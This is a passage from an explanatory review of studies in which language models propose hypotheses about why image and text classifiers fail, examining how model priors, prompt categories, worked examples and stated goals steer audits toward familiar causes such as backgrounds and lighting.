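The system still missed around four-fifths of the known biases, but not necessarily because Llama's prior was narrow. A program counted a proposal as a match only if its wording had a similarity of at least 0.9 to that of an annotated attribute. Guimard and colleagues report almost no exact matches, so a reasonable proposal in different words could easily count as a miss. The image search also made mistakes. When CLIP searched for CelebA faces with particular combinations of attributes, only a little over 40% of even its top-ranked results were right. If a search for angry people with high cheekbones returns angry people without them, the classifier's correct answers will look like errors. A larger language model might also have proposed more biases.

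A high score would not have settled the matter either, because the annotated attributes are mostly familiar things that somebody chose in advance. An auditor could name all of them and still fail to think of copyright tags or chest drains.

The comparison with Bias-to-Text does support the prior. A language model given no data found two to five times as many of the known biases as Bias-to-Text, which used the classifier's mistakes. Proposing more attributes would by itself produce more matches, but the share of detected biases that matched a known one was also higher for the language model (13% to 14% against 7% on CelebA, and about 3% against 1% on ImageNet-X).

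Part of this advantage probably comes from vocabulary. The annotations use general terms such as "background", and so does a language model that has to list attributes. Bias-to-Text produces words like "bamboo", which describe a background correctly and more precisely but would not match the general term. In a second evaluation, Guimard and colleagues avoided this problem by having a vision-language model label the real test pictures with each method's own proposals. They then scored how well the resulting accuracy gaps agreed with the method's verdicts, on a scale from −1 to 1. On CelebA, their system scored 0.22 to 0.25 and Bias-to-Text scored 0.10. On ImageNet-X, their system scored 0.26 to 0.32 with pictures from Bing, but with the other image source it only matched Bias-to-Text, at about 0.20.

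Bias-to-Text also finds problems that are unlikely to be on a list written in advance. Kim and colleagues ran it on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, and the word "cave" came up for misclassified wardrobes, which they interpret as a geographic bias. On ImageNet, the classifier mistook stethoscopes for baby pacifiers when a baby was in the picture. The method also revealed that ImageNet often labels bees as flies, a fault in the dataset that would never appear on a list of a bee's attributes. These words still need interpretation, because "cave" is how a captioning program described a room and does not explain why the classifier failed.

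### Naming the misleading difference between two classes

A language model can also suggest what a classifier wrongly relies on to tell two classes apart. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) used such suggestions in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* to correct CLIP and similar models when they serve as classifiers. Their method, RoboShot, prompts a language model to list "the biased/spurious differences" between the classes, which for waterbirds and landbirds might be "water background" and "land background". It also prompts the model for the true differences, such as beak length.

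CLIP represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers, which makes it possible to subtract an unwanted feature. Adila and colleagues give a simplified example of a landbird over water. The picture is 0.7 parts water and 0.3 parts landbird, and the class "waterbird" is 0.4 parts water and 0.6 parts waterbird. Land counts as the negative of water, and landbird as the negative of waterbird. The picture's match with "waterbird" is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10, and its match with "landbird" is −0.10, so the classifier wrongly labels it a waterbird.

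Suppose the language model's answer translates into a direction v that is 0.9 parts water and 0.1 parts landbird. RoboShot removes that direction from the picture x:

x′ = x − (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching parts and adding the results. The new picture is −0.02 parts water and 0.22 parts landbird. Its match with "landbird" is 0.14 and its match with "waterbird" is −0.14, so the classifier answers correctly. The language model's suggestion was imperfect, because v also contained a little landbird, but removing v still fixed the error. Removing a direction unrelated to the error would not help and might destroy useful information.

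Adila and colleagues measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. On Waterbirds, the standard dataset for this failure, one version of CLIP improved from 27.9% to 54.4% on its worst group, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. Removing the misleading differences alone gave 50.4%, while strengthening the true ones alone gave 30.2%, so most of the improvement came from naming the background.

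Waterbirds was a well-known example by 2023, so ChatGPT may have based these suggestions on an answer it had read. But GPT-2, a weaker model released in early 2019, months before the paper that introduced Waterbirds, also made suggestions that raised worst-group accuracy, to 39.9%. It had only completed phrases such as "waterbirds typically", which is enough to produce "water". Knowing where birds live can therefore help identify this cause, though ChatGPT's much larger gain could come from better general knowledge, a more direct prompt or familiarity with the dataset.

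The method did less well elsewhere. Adila and colleagues write that weaker language models still beat the uncorrected classifier, but their results are mixed. In twelve comparisons, covering three weaker models on four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose in six, stayed the same in one and fell in five. On two text-classification tasks where ChatGPT named the biased differences, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.2 points. One of those tasks was to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones, which has no equivalent of the water background.

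A good suggestion can still lead to a poor result. On Waterbirds, RoboShot lowered the worst-group accuracy of another classifier, ALIGN, from 50.3% to 41.0%. Adila and colleagues found that ALIGN represents the phrases for misleading differences and those for true differences so similarly that RoboShot could not remove one without the other.

### Lists that widen what people test

Without a language model, a person often writes the list, and that list may be narrower. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool to help people decide what to test. The user enters a topic, for example "online toxicity", and a language model answers questions about it, such as what types there are, what motivates it and where it happens. The questions come from 25 standard relations between concepts. Weaver then applies the same questions to the answers, which produces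 a large tree of ideas.

Yang and colleagues compared these trees with concepts that people had already collected for four tasks, including detecting pedestrians and hateful memes. On average, the trees covered 90.6% of about 144 concepts per task, and for pedestrians they covered 91.8%. Weaver used text-davinci-003, which is older than Llama 3.1, so the model's age can't explain why Classifier-to-Bias found so much less. Weaver asked many more questions, people judged the close matches by hand, and a concept counted as soon as it appeared, without having to pass a test on a classifier.

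Weaver missed two kinds of concepts. Some were very specific, such as "old photo" for hateful memes, where the tree had only "photo". Others combined two ideas that the tree usually had separately, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. Dataset-specific causes tend to look like this. For example, "flower" and "ant" are both easy to think of, but the useful hypothesis is that they occur together less often than "flower" and "bee".

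The 90.6% also measures agreement with people more than success at finding failures. For two of the four tasks, the reference concepts came from 20 graduate students who listed what they thought was worth testing. If people and language models share blind spots, the concepts they both miss would not lower the score.

The same students tested ChatGPT on classifying opinions about feminism and climate change, once with Weaver and once without. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts and a wider variety of them. Without it, they increasingly returned to kinds of concept they had already covered. A language model's prior can therefore be broader than one person's. However, the students found about 11 failing test cases in 25 minutes with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect longer sessions to favour Weaver, because people without it would run out of ideas, but the experiment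 did not test this.

### Asking many models the same question

A single list may not include every cause that language models can propose. Asking again or asking a different model could add more, depending on how much the answers differ. In the experiments described earlier, Jiang and colleagues found that repeated replies from one model were very similar. A larger study compares different models.

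*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the background, the question and the scientists' hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers discarded any background or question that revealed the scientists' answer, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from what remained.

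Models that answer directly gave hypotheses that were more alike than those of any other group. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, differed more from one another and covered a wider range of ideas. Model size alone did not explain the gap. The researchers found no evidence that models from the same company gave especially similar hypotheses, so choosing auditors from several companies may add less variety than hoped. They could not establish whether reasoning models covered a wider or narrower range of ideas than the scientists did.

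The study's hypotheses were about proteins, patients and societies, not about why a classifier fails. A scientific question also allows many reasonable answers, but a failing classifier may have one main cause, so a wider range of hypotheses helps an auditor only if it includes that cause. Still, the task resembles knowledge-driven proposing, because the models had a description of the problem but no data.

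### The missing "no difference"

Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. They write in the abstract that no model proposed one spontaneously, but their detailed results show only that every model proposed them less often than the scientists, who rarely did so themselves. Two systems that could search the web also proposed fewer than the scientists.

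In an audit, a null hypothesis might be that the classifier does equally well on men and women, or that its errors have nothing to do with the background. This is useful when an engineer has already assumed the familiar explanation, because confirming the null hypothesis frees time to look elsewhere. The errors may also follow no describable pattern, perhaps because the labels are wrong at random, and an auditor that never considers this possibility will always propose a cause.

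The risk grows with the number of proposals. Suppose an auditor proposes 20 causes, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If most of the proposals are stock causes, the one that passes will probably be a stock cause too, and it will sound convincing.

Testing can partly make up for the missing null hypotheses. Checking whether accuracy differs between day and night also tests the hypothesis that it does not, however the auditor worded its proposal. Classifier-to-Bias scores every attribute, including those that turn out to make little difference. The missing null hypotheses would do the most harm in a system that reports only the causes that passed the test, or that lets the auditor write an explanation without testing it.

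### Why the answers converge

Bao and colleagues attribute the shortage of null hypotheses to what scientists publish. Failed experiments tend to go unpublished, so a language model's training data rarely describes absent effects. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Researchers write papers about backgrounds that misled a classifier, but seldom about backgrounds they checked and found harmless. A language model trained on those papers would learn that background is a likely answer, but not how often that answer is wrong. This explanation fits the results, but Bao and colleagues did not test it by changing a model's training data.

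Preference training may also make familiar causes more likely. After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which would favor familiar causes if people prefer explanations they recognize. A survey of nearly 7,000 scientists in the same study gives some indirect support. Those who rated the models' ideas were more willing to adopt ones that resembled their own, and judged them more likely to be true, though less novel. But the study did not compare the same model before and after preference training, so it can't show how much of the convergence comes from this source.

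The scientists' ratings also suggest a problem for audits that a person supervises. If engineers have similar tastes, they will tend to pick the familiar hypotheses from a varied list and may never test the unusual ones. Letting another language model choose is not clearly better. When Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same ideas, the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and none correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure.

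### Sampling for variety

Weaver gets more varied proposals in two ways. It uses 25 relations to make the language model answer different questions about a topic. It then chooses ten concepts to show first, favouring ones that are relevant to the topic and different from each other. The 57.6% increase in concepts measures the combined effect of the tree and these recommendations, since the students' interface was otherwise essentially the same with and without them.

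Weaver's relevance measure may work against unusual causes. It uses GPT-2 to estimate how natural it sounds to write that one concept often occurs in the context of another, so common pairings score well. For an auditor looking for dataset-specific causes, the measure could rank the best candidates low.

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, take a different approach and keep sampling until the variety stops changing. Their system tries to discover scientific laws by running simulated experiments. A small language model proposes hypotheses in batches of five, and the system discards those that don't work and groups the rest by mathematical form, ignoring the particular constants. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

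H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of hypotheses in group i. The entropy H is zero if all the hypotheses have the same form and rises as they spread more evenly over more forms. Sampling stops when a new batch changes H by less than 0.1, or after 20 hypotheses. A larger model then receives a summary of the groups and proposes where to experiment next. The system favours experiments for which the rival hypotheses predict different results.

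One of the benchmarks, NewtonBench, alters physical laws so that a model can't succeed by recalling the textbook versions. The complete system recovered the right form of the law in 67.6% of cases, compared with 6.5% for its main language model alone, which could also choose experiments. In one case, the true law combined a restoring force with an unusual kind of damping. The unaided model gave the textbook formula for a simple oscillation and missed the damping. An auditor makes a similar mistake when it attributes a failure to lighting but the cause is peculiar to the dataset.

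Sampling explains only part of the improvement, because the complete system also selects experiments, fits equations and records what has failed. When Kabra and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell substantially on all three of their benchmarks without experiment selection. Varied proposals were important on NewtonBench, where the model drifted toward standard laws of physics without them. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might need less help.

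The stopping rule can also end sampling before less likely causes appear, which is a weakness for auditing. Suppose the first batch contains four hypotheses about lighting and one about background, and the second batch is the same. The entropy has not changed, so sampling stops after ten draws. A third cause with a 5% chance per draw would be absent about 60% of the time. Stable proportions give a fair estimate of what the language model tends to propose, and a model strongly biased toward a few causes will produce stable proportions quickly. Even with the maximum of 20 draws, a cause with a 0.5% chance per draw would appear in only about one run in ten.

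## How audit instructions steer the search

Rewording an auditor's instructions changes the distribution its hypotheses are drawn from, which taking more samples does not do. Researchers often print the instructions in an appendix, so readers can check which causes the auditor read about before it saw any pictures, and which causes the instructions favour or exclude. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers have to run the auditor with different versions.

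### Four categories and two examples

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA is given a classifier and the concept the classifier is meant to recognize, such as "vase". It writes short programs that fetch the real images with the highest scores, generate or edit other images, and run the classifier on them. It then revises its hypotheses about which visual attributes the classifier relies on to fit the scores.

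The instructions call for features that raise or lower the classifier's confidence, and they list four categories of bias. Contextual biases are differences between settings or environments. Demographic biases are variations across "race, gender, age, etc." Technical biases depend on lighting, angle, scale or image quality. Spurious biases are correlations between classes and "spurious features".

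The first three categories cover all the main stock causes, if race counts as skin tone and angle as pose. A copyright tag or a chest drain would belong in the fourth, spurious features, but its definition is circular and comes with no example. An agent therefore has to work out for itself what a spurious feature might be, while it can copy "lighting" from the list.

The prompt ends with two example answers, one about a dog classifier biased toward white dogs and one about a surfboard classifier biased toward surfboards at the beach. They show the agent how to phrase its conclusion, but they also suggest that a good conclusion names a colour or a background.

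The documentation for SAIA's tools contains more examples. The image-editing examples change a landscape to autumn, spring and winter, and a high-scoring photograph to night, daytime and snow. The documentation also recommends instructions of the form "change the color of". These examples are meant to teach the agent how to write code, but an agent that reuses them will test season, weather, light and colour. If SAIA's first conclusion fails its own check, a second prompt repeats the four categories but not the two model answers.

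Other parts of the prompt encourage the agent to look at the data. It must describe what the high-scoring images have in common without letting its earlier hypotheses influence the description. One tool describes images without access to those hypotheses. The agent can also view the 15 ImageNet images that the classifier scores highest, and might notice a tag in the corner. A labelling fault would be harder to find, because the tools return images and scores but not the dataset's labels.

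Li and colleagues ran SAIA on two public models. It reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and laboratories to recognize scientists, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians and favours rear and 45-degree views of bikers. Real photographs supported these findings. All four involve settings or angles, which the prompt mentions, but a model could also plausibly learn to rely on them, so the match does not prove that the prompt produced the findings.

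The classifiers that Li and colleagues built to test SAIA overlap with its prompt in a similar way. Of about 130 test classifiers, 60 depend on the gender or age of a person in the picture, 33 on the setting and 25 on the object's colour. The prompt names or gives examples of these kinds of cause, which account for about nine-tenths of the test classifiers. This may help SAIA on the benchmark without helping it on a classifier that relies on copyright tags. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's priors may limit its hypotheses. The category list could have the same effect, but they did not test SAIA without it.

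### A question that allows only backgrounds

SAIA's list begins with the words "Some bias categories include", so it allows for categories it doesn't name. The pipeline in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* asks ChatGPT only for uncommon backgrounds, which excludes other kinds of cause. ChatGPT's suggestions included deserts, caves, grasslands and volcanic areas for a sea lion, and subway tunnels and frozen lakes for a croquet ball.

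The pipeline reports the backgrounds that CLIP assigns most often to the misclassified pictures. CLIP must assign one to every picture, even if the real problem is a wrong label. The paper gives seven backgrounds for sea lions, so the most common one must be assigned to at least a seventh of the failures, whatever caused them. A count like this can look like a finding even when none of the backgrounds contributed to the errors.

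Every proposal is a background, so the over-proposal ratio depends only on how often backgrounds are the true cause. If they caused a quarter of the failures, the ratio would be 4. The paper acknowledges other sources of error, including noisy labels and pictures with several objects, and presents asking about a single kind of cause as an advantage. An engineer who suspects colour can ask about colour instead. This is reasonable if the engineer has grounds for the suspicion, but then the engineer, rather than the language model, has made the most important proposal, which is the kind of cause to look for.

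The pipeline generates pictures of each class in the chosen backgrounds and retrains the classifier's final layer on them. Accuracy on difficult groups of pictures rose by about 21% across 40 models, so the extra pictures were useful. Some of the failures also look like background errors, such as when a classifier called a wallet in a jungle a mushroom. But these results do not show that backgrounds caused most of the failures, or that asking about colour or labels would have improved accuracy less.

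### HiBug's question about human appearance

A question can also exclude backgrounds without mentioning them. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) describes a system that asks ChatGPT for attributes, uses a vision-language model to label every picture with them, and looks for groups on which the classifier does badly. For one test classifier, which decided whether a person was wearing lipstick, the question to ChatGPT was "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?"

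ChatGPT's twenty suggestions included hair colour, skin tone, gender, age, glasses and tattoos. None concerned the background, the light or the camera, because these are not part of a person's appearance. For a classifier of products in a shop, the suggestions included shape, material, price range and whether the packaging had a barcode. For ten ImageNet classes, the first suggestion was the photograph's background, and others included lighting, perspective and time of day.

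Whether a cause counts as stock therefore depends partly on the question. Gender is an obvious answer to a question about people but not to one about cereal boxes. An experimenter who counted only backgrounds and lighting as stock causes would find almost no bias in the lipstick list, even though nearly every cause on it would be plausible for any face classifier.

The system's final reports reflected these lists. For the ImageNet classes, all five rare cases it reported were backgrounds, such as snow or a bridge. For the shop products, they were shapes, colours and layouts. For lipstick, the system correctly found that the classifier's predictions followed gender, since the researchers had deliberately trained the classifier on biased data to create that pattern.

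A generic question can work well when the cause is familiar. Chen and colleagues also ran HiBug on a public benchmark of classifiers with planted correlations, such as links to gender. In 457 problems with a strong correlation, HiBug identified the right attribute 84.9% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may neglect some kinds of attribute, so the system could miss the related errors. They also expect it to do worse on uncommon tasks. To address this, they provide an interface where users can edit the list of attributes.

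### HiBug2 and the engineers' categories

Two of the same researchers later worked on HiBug2, which replaces the generic question with more detailed instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier systems concentrated on attributes of the main object, such as its colour and type, and often overlooked the background. This is a fair description of the lipstick list, but less so of HiBug's list for ImageNet.

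HiBug2 sorts attributes under three headings: the main object, the background and the whole image. These headings came partly from the interviews with engineers. GPT also adds attributes by comparing pairs of pictures, but the prompt for this step does not indicate which pictures the classifier got wrong. The comparison therefore depends on the dataset but not on the classifier's errors.

The paper prints the attributes that each system listed for a model that locates people's limbs and joints. HiBug listed ten, including posture, clothing, skin tone and, despite the criticism, surroundings. HiBug2 listed more than 40, over half of which describe the background or the whole image.

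The pictures in this test came mainly from a collection used for rehabilitation exercises in hospitals. Some of HiBug2's attributes fit such pictures well, including whether the person is standing on one leg, is on all fours or is holding their hands behind their back. Another attribute, whether a natural habitat is present, would suit pictures of bears but is odd for pictures of hospital patients. "Natural habitat" is one of the prompt's three examples of background attributes. The other two, background colour and whether the sky is visible, are also on the final list, as are brightness and contrast, the prompt's two examples for the whole image.

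GPT might have suggested brightness and contrast anyway, but "natural habitat" looks copied from the prompt. The researchers asked engineers what usually goes wrong, turned the answers into headings and added examples, and the examples reappeared as proposals. Trying to broaden proposals this way can put people's existing beliefs about failure into the prompt. Those beliefs come from experience and may well be right, but an audit that repeats them is not independent evidence for them.

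The longer list did include a less predictable attribute, whether a man-made object was present. BLIP, another vision-language model, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something like a zoo's iron fence, even though such objects seemed irrelevant to telling bear species apart. A fence is part of the background, but its link to one species depends on where people photographed the bears.

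The evidence that HiBug2's attributes are better is fairly thin. For a picture of a van, the paper compares HiBug's "color: white" with HiBug2's "background clutter: high" and "image sharpness: high". In a user study, four machine-learning practitioners tried both systems on a bear classifier. All four preferred HiBug2 on how coherent the groups were, how many failures the attributes covered, how useful the attributes were, and the overall experience. If the participants had chosen at random, all four would have preferred HiBug2 on a given criterion about 6% of the time.

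Another problem with the usefulness criterion is that it included whether the attributes matched the participants' expectations of how the model would fail. A familiar but incorrect cause would score better on this part than a surprising but correct one.

A test of model repair provides some indirect evidence. The researchers used each system's attributes to choose 500 extra training pictures for a bear classifier that was 78.0% accurate. Accuracy rose to 83.9% with HiBug2, 83.2% with HiBug and 81.7% with randomly chosen pictures. HiBug2's lead over HiBug was also about one percentage point on the two other tasks. The new instructions probably helped a little, but HiBug2 also changed how it produced the labels for each attribute, so the headings may not have caused the improvement.

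### Stating a goal

The HiBug comparison changed several things at once. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test, using text instead of pictures, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. Their system, D5, gives a language model samples from two collections of text and prompts it to propose how they differ. A second program checks each hypothesis against the samples. The researchers ran D5 with and without a statement of what the user wanted to know.

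In the first test, each pair of collections differed in two ways. For example, one might be in English and mostly about sports, while the other was in French and mostly about art. If the goal was to compare topics, the correct answer was "sports", and the difference in language was a distraction. The distraction was always the more obvious difference, because it applied to every text. In the version without a goal, the researchers replaced it with a general request to understand how the collections differed.

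On 300 such problems, GPT-4 with the checking program found the right answer 27% of the time when given the goal and 15% without it. Under the same conditions, the older text-davinci-003 scored 12% with the goal and 2% without it. In a similar test with real *New York Times* articles, GPT-4 scored 55% with the goal and 28% without it.

A goal can therefore draw a model away from an obvious difference and toward a subtler one. But Zhong and colleagues defined the correct answer as the one that matched the goal, and they did not test misleading goals. An engineer with a failing classifier does not know in advance whether to ask about backgrounds, labels or camera equipment. If the engineer asks about the wrong one, the same effect could draw the auditor away from the real cause.

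The second test had no known answers. The researchers chose 100 realistic problems and, for each one, took two hypotheses from a prompt that included the goal and two from a prompt that did not. Three of the researchers rated the 400 hypotheses without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged 79% of the hypotheses directly relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it did not.

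The raters also scored novelty, which bears more directly on the bias toward familiar causes. A hypothesis scored 2 if it was specific and hard to think of without looking at the data, and 0 if it was almost certain in advance. For airline reviews, complaints about the crew would score 1, and complaints about a language barrier with the crew would score 2. The average novelty score was 1.24 with the goal and 0.97 without it. The goal therefore made the hypotheses less predictable as well as more relevant, although the raters agreed less about novelty than about relevance.

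The goal may account for only part of this result. In the realistic problems, the description of the goal also explained where the data came from, how the researchers had divided it and who would use the answer. Knowing how a dataset was collected might help an auditor think of a cause specific to that dataset, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this information from the effect of the goal itself.

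One of the classifier-error problems in the collection compared two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using cases where only one model was right. D5 found that informal language was more common where only the second model was right. The researchers suggest that this model had seen more kinds of writing in training. This example shows that the method can be used for audits, but the researchers did not separately measure the goal's effect on classifier-error problems.

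In a later step, HiBug2 gives GPT a more specific goal, which is to propose combinations of attributes that would make one class look like another. GPT receives no information about the classifier's errors. The bear classifier's performance was 18.4% lower on the proposed combinations than overall. A simpler method, which replaced one attribute value in known failures with a similar one, found combinations on which performance was only 7.6% lower. On the two other tasks, the simpler method found the larger drops. GPT can predict real weaknesses from general knowledge when given a specific goal, but Chen and colleagues did not compare this goal with a vaguer one.

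### Letting people choose among suggestions

People can also steer an auditor as it works. AdaVision, the system in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, uses GPT-3 to suggest topics for a person to test. Its templates prompt GPT-3 for conditions that would make an object "hard to see" and for "unusual varieties" of it. The first naturally leads to fog, darkness and obstructions, and the second to rare types of the object. Neither prompts GPT-3 for other things that tend to appear in the same photographs.

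AdaVision combines the answers with topics the user has already tested, giving priority to those with high failure rates, and asks GPT-3 for more topics. Users then pick the suggestions that seem interesting or important. This loop can lead to a specific cause in a few steps, but it can also keep the search close to the topics the user tried first. If a user starts with bad weather and finds some failures, the next prompt will include weather examples, and GPT-3 will probably suggest more weather topics. The user may also prefer familiar suggestions, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey did.

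Forty people with training in machine learning or a related field tested AdaVision on image classification, object detection and captioning. Each did one 15- to 20-minute round with the full system and another with a simpler version. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full system. Twelve people found at least two distinct kinds of failure with the full system, compared with one person using the simpler version.

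Some of the discoveries were predictable, such as stop signs partly covered in snow, but others were less so. An ImageNet classifier tended to predict "cauldron" when the picture included a witch's hat, and "microwave" when it included a kitchen countertop. The full system was clearly more productive, but the simpler version lacked GPT-3's topic suggestions, automatic sorting of test results, and the search for pictures similar to earlier failures, so the study can't show how much the suggestions contributed. It also can't show whether different templates would have led people to different causes.

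### Four levers

These systems influence an auditor's proposals through the categories, worked examples, goal and evidence they provide. The table lists an example of each and what the experiments above establish about its effect.

| Lever | Example | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Named categories | Contextual, demographic, technical and spurious biases (Li and colleagues) | No controlled test |
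| Worked examples | Sky, natural habitat and brightness (Chen and colleagues) | Examples reappear in the output, but no controlled test |
| Stated goal | Compare two collections by topic (Zhong and colleagues) | Controlled test on text, with models from 2022 and 2023 |
| Evidence shown | Topics with high failure rates (*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*) | Tested only together with other features |

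In other experiments, researchers varied the evidence by withholding or relabelling examples. Chen and colleagues write that including worked examples in HiBug2's prompts improved performance significantly, but they give no figures. Zhong and colleagues gave D5 example hypotheses to make its discoveries more useful. To guard against copying, they checked that the discoveries they reported were clearly different from the examples. They left the examples out of their tests of the goal.

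Named categories and worked examples can have different effects. The probability of a hypothesis h is

P(h) = P(category of h) × P(h, given its category)

A category name mainly affects the first factor. An example can affect both, because it makes its category more prominent and suggests a particular answer within it. Suppose an auditor divides its proposals equally among SAIA's four categories and spreads its spurious-category proposals evenly over eighty dataset-specific causes. Each of those causes then has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a single draw and about a 14% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent draws.

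Suppose the fourth category is "text or marks added to the picture" instead of "spurious", and ten of the eighty causes fit it. If those ten evenly share that category's quarter of the draws, each has a 2.5% chance per draw and about a 72% chance of appearing in 50 draws. The other seventy causes no longer fit any category and may not appear at all. A concrete name makes the causes it covers easier to find but the rest harder to find, so switching to another fixed list would only change which causes are missed. An engineer could instead run several audits with different lists and combine the proposals before testing them.

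### Testing the category names

A direct experiment on SAIA would change only the category list and keep the language model, classifiers, images and tools the same. One version would keep the original list and another would remove it. A third would replace it with categories such as the source of the images, marks added to them, labelling mistakes and image processing. A fourth would substitute neutral text of the same length, to check whether shortening the prompt alone changes the agent's behaviour. The two example answers and the tool examples would need to be neutral in every version, or they would continue to suggest colours, beaches and snow.

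The classifiers would need both stock and dataset-specific planted causes. With only stock causes, removing a list that names them could make the agent look worse simply because it had lost a hint. Including both kinds would show whether the list helps with one and hurts with the other. The experimenters would also need to save every hypothesis the agent proposed before testing, and have people categorize the hypotheses without knowing which prompt produced them.

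If the agent proposed stock causes just as often without the list, its preference for them would probably come from the language model or the images. If it proposed them much less often, the prompt would be responsible for much of the preference, and engineers could fix the problem by editing a few lines. Testing the replacement list would show how easily the agent can be led toward less familiar causes, including wrong ones.

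The experiment could be small. If the first hypothesis is a stock cause in 60% of audits with the original list and 45% without it, about 170 audits per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Li and colleagues put the cost of a full ten-round audit at about $3, so all four versions would cost roughly $2,000.

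## Experiments that withhold or relabel the examples

An auditor's hypotheses can seem to come from the examples in its prompt even when it would have written much the same ones without them. Researchers can check this by prompting the auditor with and without the labelled examples. If the hypotheses are about equally good either way, they probably come mostly from the proposal prior, which is what the auditor would suggest before seeing any data. Researchers can also swap the labels, so that the examples support the opposite conclusion, and see whether the hypotheses change.

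### Three methods, with and without examples

Zhuo Liu, Ding Yu and Hangfeng He ran both tests on five tasks for *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. In each task, a language model had to suggest what distinguishes two groups. The groups were X-rays with and without pneumonia, genuine and fake hotel reviews, funny and unfunny Reddit posts, healthy and unhealthy online comments, and questions about pictures that did or did not make a vision model hallucinate. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

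The study compared three ways of generating hypotheses. Direct prompting shows the language model 30 labelled examples and asks once for five hypotheses. Iterative refinement starts the same way, then measures each hypothesis's accuracy on other labelled data, shows the model the best five with their accuracies, and asks for better ones. It repeats this three times. HypoGeniC keeps a bank of scored hypotheses and tests them on one example after another. When they have failed on enough examples, the model writes a new hypothesis from those mistakes, and the bank keeps the highest-scoring ones.

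The researchers scored each hypothesis by having GPT-4o use it to assign new cases to one of the two groups, then counting how often the assignment was right. The two groups were the same size, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Method | Best hypothesis, without examples | Best hypothesis, with examples | Average hypothesis, without examples | Average hypothesis, with examples |
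|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.62% | 68.56% | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38% | 70.20% | 66.76% | 66.68% |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66% | 67.18% | 63.76% | 63.04% |

The examples made almost no difference, and the best hypotheses were slightly more accurate without them. Two other models gave similar results with direct prompting. The best hypotheses from Qwen2-VL scored 64.98% without examples and 63.80% with them, and those from Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.40% and 64.08%. Gemini's figures omit the hallucination task, which a safety filter blocked. Showing GPT-4o 100 examples instead of 10 did not help on the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

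Only direct prompting tests the model with no data at all. In the other two methods, the version "without examples" still shows the model how its hypotheses ranked on labelled data. This feedback was useful, since refinement without examples raised the accuracy of the average hypothesis from 62.12% to 66.76%. Liu, Yu and He conclude that data helped to select hypotheses but did not help the model write them.

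Including examples did not appear to produce less obvious hypotheses, which could have justified including them even without a gain in accuracy. A language model rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 for whether they offered new insights, averaging 2.67 without examples and 2.45 with them. The difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings, which was about 0.6 or 0.7 points for most methods. Nine people also compared pairs of hypotheses from three of the tasks and chose the better one. They slightly preferred those written without examples, by 43.0% to 34.1% for hotel reviews and by smaller margins for the other two tasks. Part of such a preference may be a liking for familiar ideas, as Bao and colleagues' survey suggests.

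### Explaining a model's hallucinations

The hallucination task is the closest of the five to an audit. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether particular objects were in particular pictures. They kept the 437 cases in which it hallucinated and added 437 others chosen at random. They then asked GPT-4o to suggest when a vision model hallucinates. This made GPT-4o both the auditor and the subject model, although the researchers did not tell it so in the prompt.

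With direct prompting, the best hypothesis was 63.7% accurate without examples and 63.8% with them. Adding examples seemed to hurt iterative refinement, lowering accuracy from 66.9% to 63.7%, and to help HypoGeniC, raising it from 61.7% to 65.6%. Averaged over the three methods, accuracy was 64.1% without examples and 64.4% with them.

The study prints one randomly chosen hypothesis from each condition. Without examples, GPT-4o suggested that hallucinations are more likely when the object is partly hidden or in a cluttered environment. With examples, it suggested that they are more likely when the background is complex or cluttered. Someone could propose either cause without seeing any failures, and the hypothesis written with examples is about the background, the most familiar category of cause.

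These hypotheses also explain only part of the problem. When the two groups are the same size, the accuracy of a yes-or-no rule is

accuracy = 1/2 + (share of hallucinations that fit the rule − share of other cases that fit it) / 2

An accuracy of 63.7% therefore means that the feature was about 27 percentage points more common among the hallucinations than among the other cases. GPT-4o did not propose anything better after seeing 30 real examples. Its prior may have been too strong, 30 examples may have been too few, or there may be no single sentence that can describe when GPT-4o hallucinates.

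The two prompts also differed in wording. The prompt without examples asked for patterns in "common hallucination cases", which invites familiar answers, and defined hallucination more broadly, to include overlooking an object that is present. The prompt with examples asked for patterns in the cases provided. These differences should have made the two sets of hypotheses less alike, so the similarity of the two printed hypotheses is more striking, although one pair is very little evidence.

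### Flipping the labels

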